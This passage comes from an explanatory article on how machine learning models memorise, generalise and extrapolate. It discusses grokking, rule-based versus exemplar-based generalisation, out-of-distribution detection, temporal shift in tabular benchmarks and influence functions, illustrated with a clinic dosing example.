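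To remedy this, the researchers put the rules in the prompt, as a short program for adding two numbers, and trained the model to recite each line before carrying it out. After they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 this way on 100 sums of up to five digits, it added 12-digit numbers with over 95 per cent accuracy. The smaller Llama-2-7B reached 91.1 per cent on nine-digit sums, compared with less than 40 per cent when it wrote out the steps without the rules. In the failures the researchers examined, the models always picked the right rule but sometimes applied it incorrectly, for example by removing two digits from a list instead of one.

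These models are now several generations old, and the holes were already less clear in the larger ones. GPT-3.5 scored 97.5 per cent on base-9 sums inside a withheld block, against nearly 100 per cent on a random split. Llama-2-7B, when fine-tuned from its ordinary pretrained version, showed no obvious hole in base 9. A hole did appear when the researchers replaced the digits with letters, so that 1 + 8 = 10 became B + I = BA. The rule was the same, but the model's earlier training presumably helped less with the new notation.

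### From memorising to a general method

Sometimes a network does find a general method, but it may do so late. It first gets its training examples right while doing badly on new ones, and it succeeds on the new ones only after much more training. Researchers call this change grokking.

The usual example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. On a clock with 59 hours, 40 + 30 = 11. Earlier studies, which Hu and colleagues summarise, looked inside networks trained on such sums and found that they treated each number $a$ as an angle, $\theta_a = 2\pi a/59$. A network can then combine two numbers using identities such as

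$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

Here 40 becomes 244.1 degrees and 30 becomes 183.1 degrees. Together they make a full turn plus 67.1 degrees, which is the angle for 11.

This method works for every pair of numbers, so a network that had fully learned it would not need any particular block of examples. Hu and colleagues trained five networks with the settings from one of the earlier studies, but withheld a block containing 8 per cent of the pairs. Holes appeared again, although the same settings gave 100 per cent accuracy on a random split. A network's weights can evidently implement a real algorithm, but whether training produces one that covers every input seems to depend on which examples the training set includes. A high score on a random split doesn't show that the network has learned such an algorithm.

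### Holding back a combination of features

Another kind of test comes from psychology. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) describes a learner that sees a green diamond labelled "dax" and a purple diamond labelled "fep". If asked about a green circle, it should answer "dax", since only colour has distinguished the two labels. This is the zero-shot condition, because the learner has never seen a circle.

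In the partial-exposure condition, the learner also sees a purple circle labelled "fep". A learner that goes by colour has no reason to change its answer, because the new example fits the rule it already has. But for a learner that compares whole objects, the green circle now matches the "dax" in colour and a "fep" in shape, so it has to guess. Dasgupta and colleagues measure how case-like a learner is by the accuracy it loses:

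$$\text{EvR} = A_{\text{zero-shot}} - A_{\text{partial exposure}}$$

where $A$ is accuracy on the combination held back. A result of 0 means the learner is fully rule-like.

The researchers checked the measure on methods whose behaviour they already knew. A linear classifier scored 0, and a method that predicts from similarity to stored examples scored high. Small neural networks scored in between. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, with the word "film" as the irrelevant feature. Its accuracy fell from 84 per cent to 30.1 per cent, partly because the word was easier to learn than the sentiment. On photographs of faces, though, networks lost accuracy even after the researchers allowed for differences in how easy the features were to learn. One network recognised blond men as men 60 per cent of the time, but 75 per cent when trained without pictures of blond women.

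*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) applied the same design to transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on artificial objects, each made of two lists of 32 numbers. When a transformer learned the objects' labels during training, it was completely rule-like. When it instead received the labelled objects in its prompt, it was case-like. The test object partly matched two labels, and the transformer chose each about equally often.

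The prompt did not always have this effect. A pretrained language model with 70 billion parameters generalised from examples in its prompt in a partly rule-like way, while one with 1 billion was almost purely case-like. Chan and colleagues also got a small transformer to use its prompt in a rule-like way by first training it on sequences that required a rule.

### Why the results seem to disagree

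When networks relied on information stored in their weights, Hu and colleagues found case-like behaviour and Chan and colleagues found rule-like behaviour. Much of the conflict comes from how each test defines a rule. In Chan's partial-exposure test, a rule is a decision that uses as few features as possible. The transformers only had to use the one feature that predicted the label, and they had been trained on every value of that feature with its correct label. In Hu's addition test, the answer depends on both numbers, and in the middle of the withheld block the network had to calculate a result without any nearby example.

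Neither test can distinguish a lazy system from an eager one. A nearest-neighbour system whose distance measure counts only colour will match the green circle to the green diamond, and its answers will look entirely rule-based. A lazy learner that fits a flat surface to the nearest stored sums would also pass the withheld-square test, because $a + b$ is a flat surface. It would get 50 + 50 exactly right using only stored sums from outside the block.

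Different definitions don't fully explain the difference in results. Dasgupta and colleagues also used the partial-exposure design, and their networks generalised in a case-like way from information stored in their weights. But they used other kinds of network and, in two of their three experiments, natural data with messier features. Either the networks or the data could account for the result, and no experiment covered here separates the two.

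Rule-like behaviour is not always safer than relying on nearby cases. The clinic's decision tree was entirely rule-based, but it tested only kidney score and gave a five-year-old the adult dose. Dasgupta and colleagues make a similar point about data with many rare groups, where a rule that suits the common cases may be wrongly applied to the rare ones.

### Why memorising rare cases can pay

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a learner may have to memorise rare cases to be as accurate as possible. The argument starts from the observation that real data often contains a few common kinds of example and a long tail of rare ones. For instance, a large dataset of bird pictures will show many species from many angles, with only one example of some combinations.

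Suppose one of $n$ training examples is the only member of its kind. If that kind makes up about $1/n$ of all future inputs, memorising the example's label should help the learner classify those inputs. If the kind is far rarer, memorising the label gains almost nothing. The learner can't tell which case it is in, because it has seen one example either way. It therefore does best to memorise all such examples, including some that will never be useful.

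Feldman defines memorising by a removal test on a single case. For a learning algorithm $A$, a dataset $S$ and a case $i$ with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$,

$$\text{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

where $h$ is the trained model and $S^{\setminus i}$ is the dataset without case $i$. The seven-year-old in the clinic's records shows what this means. A simple tree learner refers the child if that record is in the training data and gives the standard dose if it isn't, so the value is 1. C4.5, with its protections against noise, gives the standard dose both times, so the value is 0.

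Failing to memorise such cases can greatly reduce accuracy. In Feldman's numerical example, there are 50,000 kinds of input, the $i$-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to $1/i$, and the learner has $n = 50{,}000$ training examples. About 17 per cent of those examples are the only one of their kind. Each of these that the learner fails to fit adds at least $0.47/n$ to its expected error, and a learner that fits them badly has an expected error about 7 percentage points above the lowest possible.

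The theory assumes that a learner can't work out a rare kind's label from other kinds. If one rule covers the rare kind and the others, as with sums, the learner has less need to memorise. A wrong label may be worth memorising if it is on the only example of its kind, because the learner has no better evidence, but it is better ignored if there are many similar examples. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far the theoretical results extend to typical datasets.

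Experiments give the argument some support. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) found that networks memorise outliers and mislabelled examples, but also examples that significantly improve accuracy on similar test images. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of features. On this view, memorising is often part of generalising well, and a network that never memorised would fail on rare inputs.

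### Deleting the weights used for recitation

A network that both memorises and follows general methods may use different parts of its weights for each. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these parts in OLMo-2 7B, a language model whose training data is public.

Their method measures curvature, which is how sharply a model's error rises when its weights change slightly in a particular direction. A direction that the model uses only to recite one passage matters a great deal for that passage but hardly at all for other text, so its curvature is low on average. A direction that many inputs share has high average curvature. To estimate these averages, the researchers ran about 20 million tokens through the model. They recorded the signals entering each weight matrix $\mathbf{W}$ and the gradients at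 its output, and used the main patterns in each to split the matrix into simple pieces:

$$\mathbf{W} = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top$$

Here $v_j$ is a pattern in the incoming signals, $u_i$ is a pattern in the gradients, and $C_{ij}$ is the size of the piece. The strengths of the two patterns multiply to give the curvature of that piece. In three of the model's layers, the researchers kept the pieces with the highest curvature until these made up 60 per cent of the total, and deleted the rest. They then compared the edited model's scores with the original's:

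| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied passage | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edit removed most of the model's ability to recite memorised text but left nearly all its ability to reason about the information it was given. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a language model only recombines remembered text. The result also matters for retrieval, because a model that reads the relevant passage seems to depend much less on these narrowly used weights than one that has to remember the fact. However, the edit made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8.

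Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78 per cent on which person runs a company, but changed by a few points at most on the most common types of fact, such as a country's largest city. This fits Feldman's prediction that limiting what a model can memorise harms rare groups most.

The loss in mathematics is harder to interpret. On one word problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original, reached 20 + 80 + 160, and gave 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest either that a model of this size has memorised its sums or that exact calculation needs directions that few other tasks use. If the second explanation is right, the edit would have damaged a general method. Low curvature shows that few inputs use a direction, so a rarely needed rule would look much like a stored case.

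The results were clearer in an image classifier for which the researchers had created the memorised cases themselves, by giving random labels to 10 per cent of the training images. After a similar edit, the model repeated only 3.5 per cent of the wrong labels, down from 81.6 per cent, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent. Most of the mislabelled images presumably had many correctly labelled neighbours, and Feldman expects memorising to do harm in that situation.

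### Chess positions and changes of format

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, looked for the same patterns in much larger models, whose training data is secret. They relied on the fact that the rules for moving the pieces are the same in every position, however unfamiliar. They asked models for the best move in 500 positions that are common in master games, 500 that they reached by ten random moves on each side, and 500 in which they put pieces on random squares. These are the percentages of answers that were not legal moves:

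| Position | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Common in master games | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| After random moves | 8.2 | 17.0 |
| Pieces on random squares | 51.6 | 72.0 |

A player who had fully learned the rules should not break them more often in unfamiliar positions. This evidence suggests that the models followed the rules most reliably in positions close to familiar ones, much as GPT-2 added most accurately on sums close to those in its training data.

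The comparison has weaknesses. Boards with randomly placed pieces differ from ordinary ones in more than familiarity, and Pleiss and colleagues recommend that future tests match positions by the number of legal moves. Answers in invalid notation, which made up 14.4 per cent of Claude's answers overall, counted as illegal. Both models ran at their lowest reasoning settings. When GPT-5, an older model, could reason for longer, its average loss per move on the random boards fell by 65 per cent. That loss was still about the value of a knight or bishop, whereas on common positions GPT-5 played like a strong amateur. Newer models may do better.

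A model can also learn a procedure in one format and fail to use it in another. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters to find the shortest time needed to finish a set of tasks when some had to wait for others. Models trained on graphs or computer code did well in that format but often failed when the same problem was written in ordinary English. Training on graphs first and English second worked much better. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained this way reached 78.2 per cent on the English problems, compared with 69.8 per cent after the same amount of training on English alone. The graph training had therefore taught the model something general, but the model needed training in English before it could apply it there.

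### Proving theorems and failing simple questions

In 2026, AI systems contributed to major mathematical results. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites a computer-checked result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. No earlier proofs existed for the systems to repeat, so these results rule out the view that such systems only repeat stored solutions. The results fit well with the idea that the systems combine known steps in new ways, as GPT-2 did on a tiny scale with column addition. They are weaker evidence of how consistently a system applies what it has learned, because a search for a proof needs to succeed only once and the checker rejects failed attempts.

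Kelly and colleagues measured consistency directly. They wrote 136 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and made three close variants of each by changing names, layout or wording while keeping the logic the same. Each of 18 models answered every version six times. If a model answers version $j$ correctly $c_j$ times out of six, its score for the group of four is

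$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \binom{c_j}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

which is the chance that four answers drawn from each version, 16 in all, are correct. The measure is strict. A model that makes one mistake in all 24 attempts scores only 1/3 for that group.

The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try, but they averaged 85.8 per cent on the strict measure. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4 per cent. These figures probably understate the models' reliability on everyday questions, because the designers kept only questions and variants that at least one model on a test panel had got wrong.

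We can learn more about rules from how the mistakes were distributed than from the totals. Failing one of the four versions in a group of questions only weakly predicted failing another, whereas a model that either had or lacked a rule for the group would tend to get all four right or all four wrong. Among the top 12 models, 61 to 85 per cent of the groups with any mistake had mistakes in just one version, and about half the overall shortfall came from versions that a model got right on some tries and wrong on others.

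Many of these mistakes may have nothing to do with rules. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and a model that miscounts the mugs may still know how to count. On mathematical and step-by-step tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3 per cent even on the strict measure. Longer reasoning helped most on these tasks, raising Gemini 4 Carbon's score from 55.1 to 97.5 per cent, compared with a rise from 66.8 to 69.9 per cent on visual tasks. Current models can therefore apply simple symbolic rules very consistently if they can reason for long enough to work through the steps.

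Kelly and colleagues did not control what the models had trained on, so they can't say whether a failed variant lay far from any training case. But different models often failed the same variant. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed one variant, which drew wrong answers in 78 of 108 attempts. The other three variants produced 11 failures in 324 attempts, so testing only those three would have given little reason to expect trouble with the fourth.

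## What each kind of system does with unfamiliar inputs

The simplest kind of unfamiliar input lies in a region where the system has no examples. The clinic's five-year-old is one such input, because the youngest of the eight patients on file is 30. A system that stores cases can detect this by measuring the distance to the nearest one, but its cases don't show what the right answer is for the child.

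An input can also combine familiar features in a new way. The clinic has a record of a 70-year-old and a record of a patient with a kidney score of 90, but no record of a 70-year-old who scores 90. Checking each attribute separately would not flag such a patient, but comparing whole cases might, because the nearest record is 18.0 away, while every patient on file has a neighbour within 14.1.

When records have many attributes, a new case can be close to a stored one even though it contains a combination never seen before. Suppose each record lists which of 50 drugs a patient takes, and a new patient takes two that no earlier patient took together. This patient may differ from the nearest record by a single drug, even if the combination is deadly. A doctor who suspects an interaction can still search the case base for patients who took both drugs and find that there are none. The doctor can't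 do this with a trained model if its training records are gone.

Finally, the input may be ordinary while the right answer has changed. If a manufacturer doubles the strength of a tablet, a 40-year-old with a kidney score of 85 still matches a stored case exactly, but the number of tablets recorded for that case is now an overdose. Researchers call this concept shift. A change in the inputs alone is covariate shift, and a change in how common each answer is, as in an epidemic, is label shift. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (Cai and Ye, 2025) notes that data collected over time can show all three at once.

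An alarm that uses only the inputs, or predictions computed from them, cannot detect a pure concept shift, because nothing it measures has changed. Stored cases help only if they are dated or someone records new outcomes. A recent case that contradicts similar older ones is evidence of a change, although a clerical error would look the same.

### How wrong the nearest answer can be

Copying the nearest answer comes with a guarantee if the right answer changes gradually. Suppose the true function $f$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and the nearest case $x_1$ has the correct answer on file. Then

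$$|f(x) - f(x_1)| \le L\, d(x, x_1)$$

so the error is at most $L$ times the distance. For the square of 4, the nearest stored case is 2, at a distance of 2. Between 2 and 4, the squares never rise faster than 8 per unit, so the error is at most 16. Copying the stored answer, 4, gives an actual error of 12.

But $L$ must hold in the gap, where there are no stored cases to measure it from. The steepest change between neighbouring stored squares is 3, from 1 to 4. Using that figure for $L$ would give a largest possible error of 6, half the true one. The guarantee also fails where the right answer jumps, such as at a strict age limit for a drug. Any mistake in the stored answer adds to the error.

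An average of the stored answers can't fall outside their range. This prevents absurd predictions, but it also means the average is wrong whenever the true answer lies outside that range. A vote among neighbours doesn't become less certain as the input gets further from the stored cases. The child's three nearest neighbours all got the standard dose, so the vote for it is unanimous.

A lazy learner that fits a line through the two nearest cases can give answers outside the range of the stored ones. It came closer than an average did on the square of 4, but if a clerk has recorded the square of 1 as 10, it gives −584 for the square of 100. So a system's behaviour far from its data depends heavily on the kind of formula it fits, as well as on when it fits it.

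### Networks outside their training range

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and uses a linear formula in each, so its predictions must eventually follow a straight line in any direction. In the experiments, this happened almost as soon as the inputs left the training range. The researchers also proved how quickly it happens for extremely wide two-layer networks. If a network learned to square numbers but continued in a straight line from 2, using the curve's slope at that point, it would give 12 instead of 16 for the square of 4, and 36 instead of 100 for the square of 10.

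These networks extrapolated well when the true function was linear and the training data extended in every direction from the origin. They did much worse when one input never varied during training, or when some inputs were always positive or always negative. Xu and colleagues suggest that this helps explain failures on new combinations. If every camel in the training photographs stands in a desert, there are no examples of camels without sand, so the data does not extend in that direction.

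A designer can sometimes avoid the problem by building the right operation into the network. A two-layer network of units that square their inputs extrapolated quadratic functions well, but a four-layer one did not, because extra layers produce higher powers. Networks designed for graphs could predict the lengths of shortest paths in graphs of unfamiliar sizes if the designers had built in the nonlinear steps the task needs. Success depended on an assumption someone had made beforehand, as it did with the quadratics fitted to the squares.

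Linear extrapolation can lead to false confidence when a network chooses among several answers. A classifier usually scores each answer and converts the scores into probabilities, which depend on the gaps between the scores. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that, under a very mild condition on the network, a ReLU classifier's confidence in some answer approaches 100 per cent as almost any input is scaled up.

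For instance, suppose the scores for two answers grow by 1.1 and 1.0 for each unit of distance. At a distance of 10, the gap between the scores is 1, and the network's confidence in the first answer is 73 per cent. At a distance of 100, the gap is 10 and the confidence is 99.995 per cent, although there is no more evidence for that answer.

Radial basis function networks do the opposite. Hein and colleagues proved that with $K$ possible answers, such a network gives each one a probability within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once the distance $r$ to the nearest centre satisfies

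$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\log\frac{\alpha}{\log(1+K\epsilon)}$$

Here $\gamma$ sets how quickly a unit's influence fades with distance, and $\alpha$ is the largest total difference between the weights for two answers. Suppose the clinic trains a network with one unit centred on each of its eight patients, with $\gamma = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 10$. The distance needed for $\epsilon = 0.01$ is 24.9. The child is 25.1 from the nearest patient, so each treatment gets a probability between 49 and 51 per cent. A doctor can see from this that the network has no basis for choosing.

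Since radial basis function networks are eager, this kind of caution doesn't require postponing generalisation until the query arrives.

Hein's theorem about ReLU networks applies only when inputs can grow without limit. Pixels have a maximum brightness, so the theorem doesn't directly cover images, but the researchers could still construct images that produced high confidence. They reduced this problem by adding noise images to the training data and penalising confident answers to them.

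### Drifting to a default answer

On images and text, networks often become less certain as the inputs become stranger. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) compared networks' predictions with the best constant answer. This is the answer that would minimise average training loss if the network ignored its input. For an ordinary classifier, it gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data. Across eight datasets, predictions generally moved towards the constant answer as the test inputs became easier to tell apart from the training data.

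The researchers traced this to the network's later layers, where unfamiliar inputs tended to produce weaker signals. The output then depended more on the network's constants, which are the same for every input. These constants by themselves gave something close to the best answer the network could give if it had to give the same one every time.

There were exceptions. Images altered to mislead a digit classifier produced stronger signals and moved its predictions further from the constant answer. In a network that estimated people's ages from photographs, blurring the faces moved the estimates towards the constant answer, but corrupting scattered pixels raised them. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

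A default answer may be unsafe. If 90 per cent of a clinic's patients need the standard dose, a classifier that falls back on its default will recommend that dose for an unfamiliar patient and give it a probability of about 90 per cent. That figure can be mistaken for confidence about the new patient, but it only reflects how many of the other patients need the standard dose.

Designers can change the default by changing what the network predicts. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible action, with 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common answers, always giving the same one earns

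$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$$

on average, so the best constant action is to abstain. These networks abstained more often as the images became less familiar, while ordinary classifiers almost never did.

However, the rewards have to suit the data. In the clinic where 90 per cent of patients need the standard dose, giving it would earn an average reward of $0.9 - 0.4 = 0.5$ under the same scheme, so it would still be the default. Only a penalty greater than 9 for a wrong dose would make abstaining the default.

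### Abstaining when the nearest case is far away

A system with a case base can use distance to decide when not to answer. For each of the clinic's eight original patients, the nearest other patient is between 7.1 and 14.1 away. If the clinic refuses to answer any query more than 14.1 from the nearest record, it will abstain on the child, who is 25.1 away. The clinic can set this limit without having any records of children or knowing that the standard dose is dangerous for them.

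The warning appears only if the measure includes age. If the clinic compared patients by kidney score alone, the child would be only 2 from the nearest patient, while most of the adults are 5 from theirs, so the child would look more typical than most of the adults.

The limit also makes the system abstain unnecessarily. A 45-year-old with a perfect kidney score of 100 is 15.8 from the nearest record, though nothing suggests that the standard dose would be wrong. With a limit of 16, the system would answer for this patient, but it would also answer for a 30-year-old with a kidney score of 30, who is 15 from the nearest record and has a combination of age and score that the clinic has never seen. The clinic needs to know how likely the system's answer is to be wrong, but distance only measures how unusual the patient is.

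Distance is also a weaker guide when there are many attributes. Suppose the cases fill a cube evenly, and an engineer wants a smaller cube around the query that contains 1 per cent of them. With $n$ attributes, each side of the smaller cube has to cover a fraction

$$0.01^{1/n}$$

of the full range. This is 1 per cent with one attribute and 10 per cent with two, but 63 per cent with ten and 95 per cent with a hundred. The "nearby" cases then come from almost everywhere.

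Distances between cases also become more alike as the number of attributes grows. If attributes vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1, the distance between two random cases typically varies by about 19 per cent of its average with ten attributes, and by about 2 per cent with a thousand. With a thousand attributes, the squared distance averages 167, and an extreme difference in one attribute can add at most 1, which raises the distance from about 12.91 to 12.95, so a child would hardly stand out among the adults if age were one of a thousand equally weighted attributes.

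Real attributes tend to vary together, which makes the problem less severe than in this calculation. A good embedding can reduce it further by leaving out irrelevant detail. But rare cases can still be hard to find, as rare words were in the nearest-neighbour language models.

### Running the same check on a neural network

An eager system can also flag inputs that are far from its training data, if someone keeps the training inputs or their embeddings. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) stored, for every training image, the embedding that an image classifier computes just before its answer. They then measured the distance from a new image's embedding to the $k$-th nearest stored one, and treated the image as unfamiliar if that distance exceeded a limit. They set the limit so that 95 per cent of familiar images fell within it.

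In the main test, on ImageNet, the alarm missed 38 per cent of the unfamiliar images. It missed 16 per cent of pictures of textures but 59 per cent of pictures from one collection of scenes. An older method that summarised each category by a bell-shaped distribution missed 63 per cent with the same network, so keeping individual embeddings helped. Sun and colleagues found that a random 1 per cent of the embeddings worked almost as well as the full set. Limiting unusually strong signals in the network reduced the misses to 26 per cent.

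These results are from 2022, and they depended heavily on how the embeddings were scaled and learned. The researchers first rescaled every embedding to the same length. Without this step, the share of missed images was 61 percentage points higher, because familiar images tended to have longer embeddings and could therefore lie far from one another. The alarm missed 55 per cent of unfamiliar images after ordinary classifier training, compared with 38 per cent after training that also drew images of the same category together.

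Unfamiliar images were harder to detect when they resembled familiar ones. With a network trained on ten categories of small photographs, the distance limit missed 2 per cent of pictures of house numbers, but 39 per cent of photographs from a similar collection with different categories. Sun and colleagues proved that a distance limit matches an estimate of the best possible detector if unfamiliar inputs are equally likely to appear anywhere outside the regions where familiar inputs are common. The second collection seems to break that assumption, because its images resemble the training data.

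Even a fairly good alarm can give mostly false warnings when unfamiliar images are rare. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 images are unfamiliar, and the alarm has the main ImageNet error rates. It will catch about 62 of the 100 but also flag 495 of the 9,900 familiar images, so only about one warning in nine will be genuine.

The classifier still produces its answer without using any stored images, so the combined system generalises eagerly and uses its cases only to assess whether the answer is reliable. The alarm also can't detect differences that the classifier fails to represent, such as differences in age.

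### Harmful and harmless novelty

An unfamiliar input does no harm if the system still gives the right answer. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tried to detect only harmful changes in the inputs. They worked with TabPFN and TabICL, two networks that make predictions from tables. Each network learns how to generalise from labelled rows by training on millions of artificial tables. A user then gives it labelled rows from a new table along with the queries, and it answers without changing its weights. It therefore generalises from the user's rows lazily, using a method it learned eagerly. For these networks, an unfamiliar query is one unlike the user's rows.

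Their alarm, CALD, uses how easily the network can be pushed to change its answers. It starts with some familiar rows with known correct answers and a batch of unlabelled new queries. It then trains the last part of the network for a few steps to answer the familiar rows correctly while changing its original answers to the new queries.

If the new queries resemble the familiar rows, these two goals conflict, and the error on the familiar rows stays fairly high. If the queries are very different, the network can change its answers to them without much effect on the familiar rows, so that error falls further. An unusually low error on the familiar rows is therefore the warning sign. To decide what counts as unusual, the system first runs the same procedure on $K$ batches of familiar queries. If it raises the alarm when the error is among the lowest fraction $\alpha$ of those results, the chance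 of a false alarm on a familiar batch is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{1}{K+1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and 99 familiar batches, this is 6 per cent. The guarantee requires the engineer to fix all the settings in advance, so it does not cover the paper's main comparison, in which the researchers chose a learning rate using data they already knew to be unfamiliar.

Across 14 datasets, CALD detected harmful changes at least as well as 15 other alarms, and it best balanced catching them with ignoring harmless ones. The mathematical proof that it can detect harmful changes covers only extreme ones, and the proof's main condition failed on all ten datasets where Nguyen and colleagues checked it. On nine of those ten, they found the expected difference in how the two goals interact, which supports the explanation but not the proof.

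CALD evaluates queries in batches, so it might show a hospital that this month's patients have become difficult for its model, but it wouldn't flag a single unusual child among many ordinary adults. It also doesn't use the correct answers for the new queries, so it cannot detect when the right treatment has changed for patients who otherwise look the same.

A model trained in advance to handle change still needs a way to detect harmful changes. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a version of TabPFN trained on artificial tables whose patterns drift over time. Every change that harmed the ordinary version also harmed this one, and the drift training made results measurably worse on three datasets.

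### Tests on data that changed over time

When household tasks appeared in neither an agent's training data nor its case base, retrieval had no general advantage over training. Tests on business data cover the related problem of gradual change, using records from one period to make predictions about a later one.

*TabReD* contains eight datasets of this kind, on subjects such as house prices, delivery times and the weather, and tests two networks that retrieve stored rows, TabR and ModernNCA. Both had beaten strong collections of decision trees on earlier benchmarks, which mostly split the data at random. On the new datasets they did worse than the trees and, on average, slightly worse than a plain neural network. TabR still had the second-best result of all the methods on the weather data.

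The designers suggest two explanations but tested neither. The stored rows may have been out of date, or the models may have retrieved the wrong rows because there were so many noisy and overlapping attributes. The median dataset has 261 attributes, compared with 10 to 23 in the earlier benchmarks.

Cai and Ye found some evidence for the first explanation. *TabReD* had set aside the most recent of the available data for choosing among versions of each model, so the models neither trained on those rows nor retrieved them. When Cai and Ye closed this gap for three models, the scores improved by an average of 1.62 per cent. ModernNCA, the only one of the three that retrieves rows, gained the most, at 2.19 per cent. They then designed a complete procedure that trained on the latest rows and used older ones for choosing among versions. These are the average ranks in the two studies, where lower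 is better:

| Method | *TabReD*, 18 methods | Cai and Ye, 11 methods |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost (trees) | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| XGBoost (trees) | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| ModernNCA (retrieves rows) | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Plain neural network | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| TabR (retrieves rows) | 6.0 | 8.1 |

The two columns cover different sets of methods, so only the order within each column is meaningful. With newer rows to retrieve, ModernNCA overtook the plain network, but TabR did not, and the trees kept their lead. Out-of-date cases therefore explain at most part of the problem. Cai and Ye also write that retrieval methods improve most when engineers split the earlier data at random. Their figures don't support this, since the plain network improved by 4.30 per cent, compared with 2.00 for TabR and 2.53 for ModernNCA.

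Keeping only the newest cases isn't always the best remedy. Cai and Ye found daily, weekly or yearly cycles in the data as well as long-term trends. For a weather forecast in December, a case from the previous December may be more useful than one from October. A system can account for such cycles only if its cases have dates and its similarity measure uses those dates.

In *TabDivER*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) call it "retrieval drift" when rows still look similar but their correct answers have since diverged. They tested 12 models and variants on six of the *TabReD* datasets. TabR and ModernNCA came last, but LimiX, a newer model that also retrieves rows, came first. LimiX chooses rows using what it has learned about how important each attribute is, so how well a system searches may matter more than whether it searches.

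The ranking needs confirmation because the scores look inconsistent with the earlier ones. Gu and colleagues report 0.909 for XGBoost on the classification tasks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the *TabReD* results for the same two datasets average about 0.77.

Gu and colleagues also tried retrieving a more varied set of rows, to avoid filling the model's input with near-copies from one outdated cluster. This raised the accuracy of TabDPT, which normally retrieves the nearest rows by plain distance, from 84.6 to 85.9 per cent. It slightly lowered the accuracy of LimiX, possibly because the extra rows were less relevant than those LimiX would have selected on its own.

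Larger differences between groups of people can also reduce accuracy. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine models that predict from labelled rows supplied by the user. In one task, the models predicted whether children had high blood lead levels, with rows from households at one poverty level and queries from households at another. A second task used rows from voters outside the American South and queries from voters in the South.

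Scores on the 0.5-to-1 scale generally fell by 0.003 to 0.060, and they fell most for the children. Models that did better on familiar data also tended to do better on unfamiliar data, but their scores fell about as much as the others'. Loza and colleagues did not run decision trees or conventionally trained networks on the same data, so the results don't show whether an eager model's scores would have fallen by a larger or smaller amount.

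## Tracing, correcting and corrupting what a system has learned

When a nearest-neighbour system gives a wrong answer, its operator can look up the retrieved cases and correct or delete the bad one. The operator of a trained network has to estimate which training examples contributed to the error, then retrain the network without them, edit its weights, or try to make it unlearn them. Retraining is the most dependable option, but it requires the original data and, for a large language model, an enormous amount of computation.

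### Tracing an answer to training examples

Influence functions estimate how a model's error on a query would change if one training example had been missing. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula

$$\mathcal{I}(z,z') = \nabla L(z')^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

where $L$ is the loss, $z$ is the training example and $z'$ is the query. As in the neural tangent kernel, two examples score highly if changing the same weights affects both in the same way. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the average training loss, and its inverse corrects for the fact that some weights can change more freely than others.

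In the squares example, a clerk records the square of 1 as 10, and the fitted line gives 7.4 for the square of 4. Applying the same calculation to the answer instead of the loss gives an estimate that removing the bad record would lower the answer by 3.18. No other record has an estimate as large, so an engineer would check the bad one first. Refitting the line without that record actually lowers the answer by 4.54, to 2.86. The estimate is too low because the formula takes the effect of slightly reducing the record's weight and scales it up proportionally to estimate the effect of removing the record completely.

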